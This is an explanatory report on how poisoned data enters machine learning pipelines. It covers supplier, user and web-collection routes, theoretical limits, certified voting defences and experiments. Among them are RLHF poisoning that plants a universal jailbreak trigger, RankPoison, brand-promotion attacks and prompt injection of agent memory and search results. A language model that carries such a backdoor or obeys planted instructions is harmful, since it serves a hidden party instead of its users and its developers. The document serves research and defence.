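# How Poisoned Data Enters Machine Learning Systems: Data Suppliers, Users and Data Collection

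## The training pipeline and the three ways in

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a machine learning model learns. Training adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of internal numbers, until its output fits the examples, so anyone who supplies examples has some influence over the result. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the first known attack dates from 2006, when researchers misled a program that learned to recognise computer worms, and work on spam filters followed in 2008. Language models have widened the problem because their developers gather text from millions of strangers.

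Three kinds of people can introduce poisoned data into a training pipeline. Data suppliers, who sell, label or give away training data, may be dishonest or have a dishonest employee. Users can give misleading input or ratings to a self-learning system, which its developer keeps updating from user input or ratings after deployment. Finally, anyone who can change a website, sensor reading or software environment before the developer collects data from it can plant material there without dealing with the developer.

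### From raw web pages to a finished model

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, lists the usual stages as data acquisition, pretraining, fine-tuning, preference tuning and inference (using the finished model). Most developers keep the details private, but the Allen Institute for AI published the data and code for every stage of its Olmo 3 models, which makes them a good case to follow.

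The pipeline begins with data collection. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that started from 104 dumps of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The dumps held 252.6 billion documents. The team added academic PDFs from the institute's own crawler, computer code from GitHub, scientific papers and Wikipedia. Strangers wrote nearly all of this material, so collection is the widest insertion point, meaning a place in the pipeline where poisoned data gets in.

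Curation then removed most of this data. Filters for spam, adult sites, odd lengths, repetition and languages other than English cut the web documents to 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and then removing near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion. A classifier scored these for quality, and the team sampled by topic and score, repeating the best documents up to seven times. The final mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those collected.

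That ratio is a poor guide to a planted item's inclusion probability, the chance that it ends up in the final training set. A competent English page written to pass the filters is more likely than the average page to get in, and about a third of the 9.7 billion surviving pages entered the mix. Curation makes mass copying less effective, since it reduces a thousand copies of a page to one. But the software kept the most recently crawled version from each cluster of near-copies, so a late, altered copy could replace the original. The quality classifier was trained partly on WildChat, a public collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot, so outsiders' text influenced the filter as well as the corpus.

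In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across 5.9 trillion tokens, 76% of them from web pages. A shorter "midtraining" stage follows, on 100 billion tokens of higher-quality material. Almost 6% of that is question-and-answer cards generated from Reddit, and other portions are chains of reasoning generated by other organisations' models.

Fine-tuning teaches the model to respond to requests. The team fine-tuned the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model on about 2.25 million examples, including 76,209 prompts from WildChat, 6,647 from the volunteer project OpenAssistant and 97,156 from Aya, a multilingual collection. The team used DeepSeek R1, another company's model, to write the answers to the chat prompts. Someone who planted a prompt in WildChat would therefore have controlled the prompt but not the answer paired with it.

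Preference tuning trains a model on judgements of which of its answers are better. Olmo 3 learned from pairs of contrasting answers, and then from reinforcement learning, in which software could check many of the results, for instance by running code against tests. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose pipeline Vassilev and colleagues use as their example, relied more on hired people, who wrote ideal responses and compared outputs. A second model learned to predict those comparisons, and reinforcement learning then trained the main model to give answers that the second model scored highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Such datasets are small compared with a web crawl, so each worker contributes a much larger share of the data.

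Some models never learn from their users after release. Olmo 3.1 Think, for example, was an update made by running reinforcement learning for longer on the same dataset. But spam filters and malware scanners take in new samples all the time, and Microsoft's chatbot Tay did too in 2016.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) treats pretraining as the last stage a complete outsider can reach, because attacks on later stages assume access that ordinary web participants lack. Olmo 3's chat prompts suggest that outsiders can sometimes reach later stages too. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise points out that organisations often depend on crowdsourcing and open-source contributions for their instruction data, which are hard to vet. Still, the outsider has to guess which collection a developer will use, possibly years ahead.

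### Doses and aims

If an attacker plants *k* examples in a dataset of *N*, the poison count is *k* and the poisoning rate is *k*/*N*. A thousand planted documents among the 3.87 billion used in Olmo 3's pretraining would be a poisoning rate of roughly 0.00003%. The same number among its fine-tuning examples would be 0.04%, some 1,700 times as high. Whether an attack's success depends on the count or the rate matters a great deal for the web route, where the attacker can add pages but the developer can lower the rate by adding more.

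Attacks also differ in purpose. Availability poisoning makes a model worse overall. In the 2008 spam work, the attackers' junk emails contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter trained on them began to block legitimate mail too. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output only on a few chosen inputs.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. The first example, BadNets (2017), added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels; afterwards the classifier put any image with the patch into the attacker's chosen class. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of tests in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. Backdoors preserve accuracy on clean inputs, as *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) notes, so an ordinary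 accuracy test will miss them.

Attacks also differ in whether the attacker controls the labels. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example from sentiment analysis, where a sentence praising a politician must be labelled "positive" in a "clean-label" attack but can be given any label in a "dirty-label" attack. Clean-label backdoors typically require more poisoned examples, but Vassilev and colleagues argue that they are more realistic because someone other than the attacker often assigns the labels. For example, an attacker can submit a file to a malware database, but antivirus software labels it.

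### Three attackers and a shopping assistant

Suppose a kettle maker wants an AI shopping assistant to favour its brand slightly but consistently whenever someone asks about kettles. It wants the assistant to keep working otherwise, because customers would stop using a broken one. This is targeted poisoning, or a backdoor with the word "kettle" as its trigger. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use, but here the customers would supply the trigger themselves.

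The firm could go through a data supplier by bribing annotators at a labelling company, getting its own people hired there, or giving away a useful-looking set of shopping questions and answers. Annotators who write example answers would recommend the brand. Those who only compare answers would pick whichever one mentioned it, but could not promote the brand when neither did.

The user route works only if the assistant learns from its users. The firm would open many accounts, ask about kettles, and give high ratings to answers that named its brand. After the next update, it could ask again, check whether the assistant named the brand more often, and adjust its approach. However, its ratings would be mixed with those of genuine customers, and it could only reward mentions of the brand if the assistant already made them occasionally.

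The firm would reach the collection stage by publishing buying guides, posting in forums and editing pages that crawlers visit, then waiting for the text to be collected. It would need no one's permission, but it would learn very little about whether the plan was working. Much of this activity would look like marketing. An enthusiastic review is poison only because of the purpose behind it, and no filter can detect that purpose from the page.

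| | Data supplier | User of a self-learning system | Manipulator of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can write the example? | Yes, when the job is writing; raters only judge existing answers | The prompt, yes; the model usually writes the answer | Yes, though curation may trim or drop it |
| Can choose its label? | Often; labelling may be the whole job | Partly, through ratings that mix with other users' | Plain text needs none; an image's caption can serve as one |
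| Can choose its timing? | Within the delivery schedule | Picks when to act, not when the update comes | Picks when to publish, rarely when the crawler calls |
| Can see the result and try again? | Only if the work continues past a release | Yes, by querying the system after each update | Slowly, from one new model to the next |
| Can be traced? | Most easily, through contracts and batch records | Through account logs, which throwaway accounts weaken | With difficulty; the page may survive in an archive without its author's name |

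The largest gap is in timing, and the timing row does not show its size. Olmo 3's Wikipedia text dates from March 2023 and its Common Crawl pages from no later than December 2024, but the models came out in late 2025. A kettle firm that edited an article for that Wikipedia snapshot would have waited more than two years to see the result, while a user of a system with daily updates would wait a day.

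Some real cases fit more than one column. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors that guard industrial plants. Operators retrain these detectors on readings from the running plant to keep up with gradual changes in the equipment. An attacker who imitates the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining can teach the detector to overlook a later attack. This attack manipulates a data source, but it has the feedback and timing of a self-learning system.

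### How NIST and the security agencies sort the routes

Two official documents from spring 2025 cover this subject, and neither is organized mainly by who the attacker is. In one, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Data poisoning requires one capability, "training data control", regardless of who has it.

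The taxonomy therefore covers the three routes in different places. For generative AI, the chapter on supply-chain attacks covers scraped web data, as well as instruction tuning and RLHF, which may involve large numbers of human participants. Self-learning systems appear in the half on predictive AI, among real-world incidents involving Gmail's spam filter, the malware service VirusTotal and the chatbot Tay, which is an odd fit there. The index can mislead readers because it lists data poisoning under availability and integrity violations and only model poisoning under supply-chain attacks, although data poisoning is the first attack listed in the supply-chain chapter.

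The second document is the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It addresses organisations that run AI systems, and it names three areas of risk:

- **Data supply chain**, a concern at all six stages of the life cycle, from planning to monitoring.
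- **Maliciously modified data**, a concern from the collection of data onwards.
- **Data drift**, the natural change of incoming data over time, a concern once the system is in use.

The agencies divide web datasets in the supply chain into three types. The first is curated lists of links, where anyone who buys an expired domain can replace the content behind a link ("split-view poisoning"). The second is periodic snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia, where an attacker can edit the site just before it is copied ("frontrunning"). The third is plain web crawls, which have no trusted curator and no original version to compare against. The agencies also warn of insiders who alter data after it arrives, and want user feedback to meet the same security standards as training data.

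Both documents treat scraped web pages as a supply-chain issue, alongside data from a contractor. The agencies also cover flaws that arise without an adversary, namely missing metadata, statistical bias, accidental duplicates and drift, which NIST leaves out. They classify attacks on finished models, such as extracting private training data, as "maliciously modified data", whereas NIST separates poisoning, evasion and privacy attacks. NIST is more useful on hired raters because it identifies RLHF as a stage open to poisoning, while the agencies mention RLHF data only as something to authenticate with digital signatures.

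In practice, the attacks differ most in how they would look to the system's operator. The NSA and its partners advise that gradual change in a system's performance more likely means drift, and abrupt change more likely means an attack. This rule of thumb fits availability poisoning, which Vassilev and colleagues also consider usually detectable from standard performance metrics, but not the kettle maker's attack, which would affect a small fraction of queries and could build up over months. NIST describes targeted attacks as "notoriously challenging to defend against", and an operator who relied on the agencies' rule would probably mistake this one for drift.

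### Poisoned reading matter and tampered weights

The word "poisoning" now also covers attacks that don't involve training. Many assistants search the web or a document store before answering, and an attacker can plant text for them to find. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested this on agents that search the web and write reports. They simulated altered search results to avoid changing the live web. Adding as few as 13 words to a single page's snippet led 38–51% of reports to mention a planted name when the search engine returned that snippet.

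Poisoned data can also enter through an assistant's memory. Over 60 days, security researchers at Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links. Clicking one sent the user's assistant a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were all real businesses with the same goal as the kettle maker. How well the trick worked varied by assistant and over time.

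In both cases the attacker changes what the model reads but not its weights. NIST therefore classifies poisoned document stores as indirect prompt injection, which requires the attacker to control resources that the model consults at run time. If a moderator deletes the forum comment or a user clears the memory, it stops influencing later answers. But once a model has been trained on a planted text, deleting the original doesn't change the model. The same comment can both steer an agent that retrieves it and enter a training set when a crawler copies the page.

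Vassilev and colleagues classify direct tampering with weights as model poisoning rather than data poisoning. An attacker may publish a ready-made model with a backdoor, or exploit federated learning, in which many participants train copies on their own devices and send back changes to the weights instead of data. The kettle maker could try this by releasing a free "shopping model" for others to build on. This would be model poisoning if a developer adopted the model itself, but if the developer only used it to write training answers, as Olmo 3's team did with DeepSeek R1, the kettle maker would be a data supplier.

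## What theory says about how much an attacker can change

Theorists have studied dishonest training data since the 1980s. Their earliest results fit data suppliers best, because a firm that delivers a tenth of the data controls a known share of it. Leslie Valiant proposed the standard model, called malicious noise, in 1985, and *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) worked out the limits of learning under it. In this model, a learner receives labelled examples one at a time. With probability β the attacker chooses the example; otherwise it is honest and random. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution of honest examples and the learner's internal state.

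The learner must find a rule that gets less than a share ε of the positive examples wrong, and less than ε of the negative ones. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee this once β, the probability that an attacker controls any given training example, reaches ε/(1+ε). For an error of 10%, the limit is 1/11, or about 9.1%. This limit applies to almost any kind of rule, and neither more data nor faster computers can raise it.

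### Two worlds that produce the same data

The proof constructs two worlds that the learner cannot tell apart. Suppose a program is learning to separate good kettles from bad ones. Nobody disputes 90% of the good kettles or 90% of the bad ones. In world A, Ash makes all the remaining good kettles and Birch makes all the remaining bad ones. In world B, the two makers are swapped.

Suppose an attacker supplies 100 of the 1,100 kettles labelled "good". In world A, the honest examples are 900 undisputed kettles and 100 from Ash, and the attacker adds 100 from Birch. In world B, the two brands are swapped. Either way, the learner receives 900 undisputed kettles and 100 of each brand. The attacker does the same to the examples labelled "bad", so the learner can't tell which world it is in. If it decides that Ash kettles are good and Birch kettles are bad, it is right in world A but gets 10% of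 the good kettles wrong in world B. An attacker with more than 1/11 of the data can cause the same error by making the extra examples honest.

The attacker in this example only had to match the 100 honest examples about the disputed brand, not outnumber the 900 undisputed kettles. So if a topic makes up 0.01% of the data, a supplier needs to contribute only about 0.01% of the data to cancel out the honest evidence on it. If a backdoor's trigger never occurs in honest data, there is no honest evidence to cancel, and the bound gives no minimum number of poisoned examples. This is consistent with the later experimental finding that the number of poisoned examples needed to backdoor a language model stays nearly constant as the dataset grows.

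Below the limit, learning can succeed. Kearns and Li showed that for finite classes of rules, if β is below ε/4, a learner will succeed by picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples in a large enough sample. A supplier with 2% of the data could not keep such a learner's error much above 8%, though finding the best rule may take an impractical amount of computing. Learning also takes more data as the noise rate approaches the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that a learner facing a noise rate Δ below the limit needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where *d* measures the complexity of the rules. Reducing Δ by a factor of ten multiplies the first term by a hundred.

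Learners tolerate malicious changes less well than random errors. Some can cope with random label error rates approaching one half. Learners that see only positive examples are much more vulnerable to an attacker. For rules that require a combination of yes-or-no features, Kearns and Li put the malicious error rate such learners can tolerate below ε/(*n* − 1), where ε is the target error and *n* is the number of features. With 101 features and a target error of 10%, that bound is 0.1% of the data.

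### Moving a detector's centre step by step

Users of a self-learning system may control little of its data at any moment, but they can keep submitting more. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses this for a simple detector that learns what normal network traffic looks like. The detector stores the average of past data points, called the centre, and accepts any new point within a fixed distance of it, called the radius. Each accepted point then updates the centre.

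Suppose an attacker wants to get a malicious request past the detector, and the request lies four radii from the centre. The detector would reject it now, so the attacker first sends acceptable requests from the edge of the permitted region, on the side nearest the malicious request. Each one moves the centre slightly in that direction, so the next can lie a little further out. Once the centre has moved three radii, the detector will accept the malicious request. Kloft and Laskov proved that this is the attacker's best strategy.

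The number of poisoned points needed to move a detector's centre depends on how the detector weighs old data. Suppose the detector starts with *n* = 1,000 clean points and counts every point equally. The first poisoned point moves the centre by about 1/1,000 of a radius, but the thousandth moves it by only about 1/2,000, because the average now covers twice as many points. Together, *i* poisoned points move the centre by about ln(1 + *i*/*n*) radii. Moving it *D* radii therefore takes about *n*(e^*D* − 1) points, or about 19,100 for three radii.

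If each update instead has a fixed weight of 1/1,000, old data gradually lose influence and every poisoned point moves the centre by 1/1,000 of a radius, so moving it three radii takes 3,000 points. The gap between the two methods grows quickly with distance. Moving the centre ten radii would take 10,000 points with fixed weights but about 22 million with equal ones. But operators can't just choose equal weights, because a detector that gives old data as much weight as new data can't keep up with legitimate changes in traffic.

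Both figures assume that the attacker sends all the traffic. Honest traffic pulls the centre back, more strongly the further it has moved. If the attacker controls a share ν of the points, the average outward push is proportional to ν and the pull back to (1 − ν)*D*. They balance at *D* = ν/(1 − ν). An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by only about 0.05 radii on average, however long the attack lasts, and moving it three radii takes 75% of the traffic. Solving for ν gives ν = *D*/(1 + *D*), which has the same form as the malicious noise bound, where the attacker also has to offset the honest data.

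This cap holds only if the detector keeps accepting honest points. As the centre drifts, some honest points fall outside the radius and stop pulling the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore assumed that the operator monitors the false alarm rate and, if it passes a set limit, restores a safe version and pauses learning. If the limit is low, the cap hardly changes.

They also tested the attack on recorded web traffic, using malicious requests from 20 classes of exploit against detectors trained on 250 requests. With full control of the incoming data, the attacker had to replace at most 35% of the original number of points. The real exploits were evidently much closer to normal traffic than the example's distance of three radii.

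### Attackers who watch the model learn

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) extended the analysis to linear classifiers that are updated after every example. The attacker knows the whole data stream in advance and may change up to *K* examples. The attacker also has to choose which examples to change, because an early example influences every later version of the model. One strategy, "teach and reinforce", poisons a block of examples at the start and then spaces the remaining changes evenly through the stream.

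In Wang and Chaudhuri's study, attackers who took account of the order of the data did significantly more damage than those who ignored it. Classifiers whose updates shrank quickly were more vulnerable, whereas in Kloft and Laskov's analysis shrinking updates protected the detector. This is probably because Kloft and Laskov's detector had 1,000 clean points before the attack began, while Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker could poison the earliest and most influential examples, and later honest data had too little weight to undo the harm. A company that launches a self-learning system without trusted past data is vulnerable to the same kind of early attack.

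*Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) drops the unrealistic assumption that an attacker knows what other users will do next, and treats the attack as a control problem. The attacker observes the current model, chooses a change to the current example, sees the result and plans again. The paper derives an upper bound on what the attacker loses by not knowing the data distribution, and its experiments produced near-optimal attacks without that knowledge. Keeping future data secret is therefore a weak defence. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) found that under a more realistic threat model, the attacker's success against standard defences depended on how easy the learning problem was.

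Guarantees against attackers of this kind are still rudimentary. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates the most damage, on average, that an attacker can do while observing every update and supplying a fixed share of the data. The work is motivated by models tuned on feedback from untrusted users, but it covers only estimating an average and linear classifiers with two classes.

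### Guarantees by vote

Much stronger guarantees exist for classifiers that a developer trains on a fixed dataset. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into *k* separate shards and trains one model on each. A fixed formula assigns each example to a shard using only that example's content, so adding one example doesn't move the others to different shards. To classify an input, the models vote and the most common answer is chosen. Adding or deleting one example therefore affects only one shard and changes at most one vote.

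Suppose 25 models vote 16 to 9 that a kettle review is genuine. Each poisoned example can at worst turn one "genuine" vote into a "fake" vote, which narrows the gap by two. Three poisoned examples could narrow the vote to 13 to 12 at most, but a fourth could reverse the result. The guarantee, or certificate, for this review is therefore three examples. It would be eleven for a review with a 24 to 1 vote. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

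The developer does not need to know which examples are poisoned, or to start from a clean dataset. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the method also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. But a certificate guarantees only that the poison did not change the answer, which may still be wrong.

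The main drawback is lower accuracy, since each model learns from a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi's results on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German road signs (GTSRB) show how much the loss varies. The last column gives the number of training images that could be inserted or deleted with half of the test images still guaranteed a correct answer.

| Dataset | Training images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
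|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Fifty images are enough for a model to learn digits, but not photographs. More shards raise the highest possible guarantee, which is *k*/2, but they also weaken each model, and on the harder datasets this loss outweighed the gain. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that this trade-off is unavoidable: if the best possible learner needs *n* clean examples to get an input right, then no method trained on *N* examples can withstand more than roughly *N*/*n* poisoned ones. The paper shows that, if the conjecture is true, voting across shards is within a constant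 factor of the best possible defence, given a sufficiently data-efficient learner.

A developer can defend much better against a labelling firm that cannot change the images. All the models can then learn general features from every image, and only the labels need to be split into shards. With 1,000 shards, this version tolerated 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 with 89% accuracy. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) goes further by using the voting networks' internal details to calculate their worst-case robustness.

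### Why the vote does not carry over to language models

Each token a language model writes depends on those before it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, point out that a certificate for the tenth token is therefore worthless if the attacker can change the third. The number of possible answers is also enormous, and most differences between them are harmless, so a reply that begins with "To" instead of "You" does not necessarily mean the model has been compromised.

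They therefore separate stability, where no token changes, from validity, where the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. Suppose 25 models vote on the next word, with 12 votes for one harmless word, 11 for another and 2 for a harmful one. A single poisoned example could move the second harmless word ahead of the first. The attacker would need seven poisoned examples to make the harmful word win, taking four votes from the first word and three from the second. Their algorithm calculates how many poisoned examples a harmful output requires, for whole phrases as well as single words.

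Ghitu and Wicker applied voting among models to fine-tuning and preference tuning. They obtained guarantees for an agent's tool calls with up to 0.5% of the dataset modified, and in practical backdoor tests the voting cut attack success rates from 40–48% to below 6%. For preference tuning, the guarantees that no token would change covered only eight tokens, and supervised fine-tuning was substantially more secure than direct preference optimisation, a common way to train on pairs of answers. All the models have to run to produce each answer, which causes a delay. Fine-tuning only part of each model reduces the delay but weakens the guarantee.

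This approach is much less suited to pretraining. Guaranteeing that 1,000 planted documents could not change an answer would take at least 2,000 models, even if every model gave the same answer. Splitting Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens among them would leave each with about 3 billion, far too few to train a competitive model.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A developer that can't rule out poisoning in advance may not be able to detect it afterwards either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that finding a backdoor by examining the finished model can be impossible. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans, and the company wants to sell customers a slight change to their applications that guarantees approval.

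One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a check that overrides the model's normal decision when part of an application contains a valid signature. Unless the bank could forge signatures, it could query the model for years without finding an input that triggers the backdoor. Seeing some doctored applications would not help it make another. This backdoor can also survive further training.

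A bank that examined the weights might notice the signature check. The second construction can't be detected that way either, though Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for certain simple networks with one hidden layer. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data but tampers with the random numbers used to set up the network. To tell the resulting model from one trained without tampering, the bank would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are intractable.

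The attacker in both cases is the trainer, not someone who supplies data. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that poisoning alone would leave detectable traces. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, has since proved a related limit for backdoors that depend on the labels or answers attached to poisoned examples. The attacker can't install a rule for recognising triggers if it is too hard for a model to learn through ordinary training. If a model can learn the rule that way, a defender with as many labelled examples of it can run the same training and learn it too.

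Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about sequences of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position, the attacker's models followed it with 86–94% accuracy after 10,000 trigger examples, and the defender's reconstructions were 85–93% accurate. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both were no more accurate than chance. The attacker's models had largely memorised their training examples without learning the rule.

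This offers limited reassurance because the defender needs the model's weights and a representative set of inputs, labelled by whether they set off the backdoor. A developer who doesn't suspect a backdoor has no such set. Kaneko found that an existing search method could generate usable examples when the trigger combined up to eight phrases, but it usually failed at ten. The proof also doesn't cover attacks that optimise the training inputs themselves to suit the hidden rule.

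### Where real pipelines break the assumptions

Under malicious noise, the examples an attacker can replace are selected at random, so the attacker cannot choose them. This describes a dishonest annotator who receives random tasks fairly well. A supplier who can edit a whole collection may instead choose to corrupt the most informative records, which theorists call nasty noise. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that whether nasty noise makes efficient learning harder than malicious noise does depends greatly on whether the learner must work for every possible distribution of data or only a known one.

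A partition certificate covers a certain number of changes to the final training set, but an outsider changes the raw data before it is curated. During curation, one planted page might displace a legitimate near-copy, influence a quality filter or be turned into several question-and-answer cards in different shards, so a guarantee that holds for ten changed training examples may not hold for ten planted pages. However, most planted pages may never reach training, so how much an attacker can change also depends on how likely each page is to be included.

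Most of these attackers also know far more than real ones. A guarantee that holds against them also holds against weaker attackers, but their extra knowledge makes attacks look easier than they are. For instance, someone who edits web pages cannot see the current model's weights or the rest of the dataset.

Finally, the moving-centre analysis assumes that honest data stay the same while the model changes, but in a shopping assistant they would change too. If poisoned ratings made the assistant recommend one kettle more often, honest customers would also see, buy and rate that kettle more often. Good ratings from these customers would reinforce the attacker's ratings and weaken the pull of honest data, which limits the damage in Kloft and Laskov's model.

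## Experiments on dishonest data suppliers and labellers

Someone who works for a data supplier can often write both the input and the approved answer, and add them to a dataset small enough that one person's work makes up a noticeable share of it. In a team of 20 labellers who label equal amounts, each produces 5% of the labels.

Since 2017, researchers have tested what a dishonest data supplier or labeller could do. They almost always simulate the attacker by altering a dataset themselves and training a model on it. Their results therefore apply to poisoned data that a developer has already accepted, and don't measure how often a worker could get such data past a supplier's checks.

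### A dishonest trainer

The first of these experiments gave the attacker more control than a data supplier has. In 2017, training a large image classifier could take weeks on many graphics processors, so companies often paid a cloud provider to do it or adapted a model that someone else had published. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who chooses the network's design, sends it to a dishonest provider, and tests the finished model on images the provider has never seen. The provider plants a backdoor by adding copies of some images to the training data, each marked with a trigger and given the wrong label.

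For handwritten digits, one trigger was a single bright pixel in a corner. Gu and colleagues trained a model for each of the 90 ways to misread one digit as another. On clean images, each model's error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network, so the customer's test would not have detected any of them. On images with the pixel, every model gave the attacker's chosen answer more than 99.9% of the time.

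They then tested American road signs, using a trigger the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored model classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs, depending on the sticker's design, while its average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three percentage points of the honestly trained model's 90%. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it stuck on it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

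Retraining weakened the backdoor without removing it. Gu and colleagues took a model that misread any American sign with a yellow square and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained model recognised 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the square, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a model without the backdoor. When the attacker first strengthened the neurons that responded to the square, accuracy on marked signs fell to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean signs also fell.

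A data supplier could not edit the neurons like this, and in some of the digit attacks the team also had to change the training settings. But the attacks relied mainly on the poisoned images. Later researchers studied attackers who control only the data.

### Annotators who approve harmful answers

RLHF relies on a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which answers people prefer. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) modelled their attacker's role on that of the workers who produced Anthropic's public preference dataset. Each worker wrote prompts, read two answers to each and marked the better one.

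A dishonest worker in that job could write a harmful request, add a secret trigger word at the end, and mark the more harmful answer as better. The aim is to make the model refuse harmful requests unless they contain the word. This goal is much broader than that of most earlier backdoors, because the word should work on any request, including those on topics the worker never wrote about.

Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on about 42,500 conversations from the dataset, adding the trigger word to some prompts and swapping the labels on their answers. They trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Poisoning 212 conversations, or 0.5%, was enough to corrupt the reward model. With the trigger present, the smaller reward model picked the safer of two answers 43% of the time, down from 73%. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall. Six other triggers, including a single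 character, worked about as well.

The final chat model was much harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared only when the attacker had poisoned 5% of the conversations, about 2,100 of them, and it grew stronger at 10%. The larger model was no more resistant than the smaller one. Once in place, the backdoor worked on unfamiliar requests, whereas fine-tuning on the same poisoned data without reinforcement learning produced no such general backdoor. Reinforcement learning therefore made this attack harder to carry out but more powerful when it succeeded.

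Attackers with narrower aims needed less poisoned data. A backdoor limited to prompts about murder succeeded at a poisoning rate of 3%, though it had little effect on other topics. Running the reinforcement learning stage twice also let the general attack succeed at 3%, but the attack was weaker than with one run at 5%. Rando and Tramèr take this as a sign that the poisoning rate matters more here than the number of times the model is trained on a poisoned prompt.

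### Raters who can only choose

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) objected in *RLHFPoison* that earlier attacks relied on raters writing prompts, which many never do, and on strange trigger words, which are easy to find in a dataset. In their own attack, RankPoison, the attacker only reverses existing judgements. This is meant to make the model's answers longer, which costs customers money because companies often charge by the token.

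RankPoison chooses which judgements to reverse in three steps:

1. Find the pairs in which the rater preferred the shorter answer.
2. Keep those in which an honest reward model sees the least difference between the answers, because reversing them does little harm to the model's safety training.
3. From these, reverse the pairs with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the whole dataset.

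The team used a public dataset of 330,000 safety judgements and a model with 7 billion parameters. The average answer grew from 63 tokens to 86, and 73% of answers were longer than the honest model's. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%. For comparison, the team skipped the last two steps and picked pairs at random from those in which the shorter answer had won. Answers then averaged 74 tokens, and 13.7% of them were harmful. Careful selection therefore made the attack stronger and harder to notice.

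Wang and colleagues also tried to limit the effect to questions beginning with "How". The poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean model to 70% of these questions and to 54% of other prompts. This backdoor is weaker than the one triggered by the secret word, but its trigger would not look odd to anyone checking the data.

### Paid praise in a public dataset

The kettle maker's plan most resembles the attack in *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024). The attacker adds comparisons to a free preference dataset that developers download, to make the finished model mention a chosen name, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, in a favourable or unfavourable tone. The attack uses no trigger.

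Another language model, PaLM 2, wrote the poisoned answers by adapting good answers from the dataset to mention the name. The attacker then built three kinds of comparison. For a favourable campaign, these ranked a favourable mention above a poor answer, a favourable mention above an unfavourable one, and a poor answer with no mention above an unfavourable mention. The third kind teaches the reward model that saying nothing about the brand is better than criticising it.

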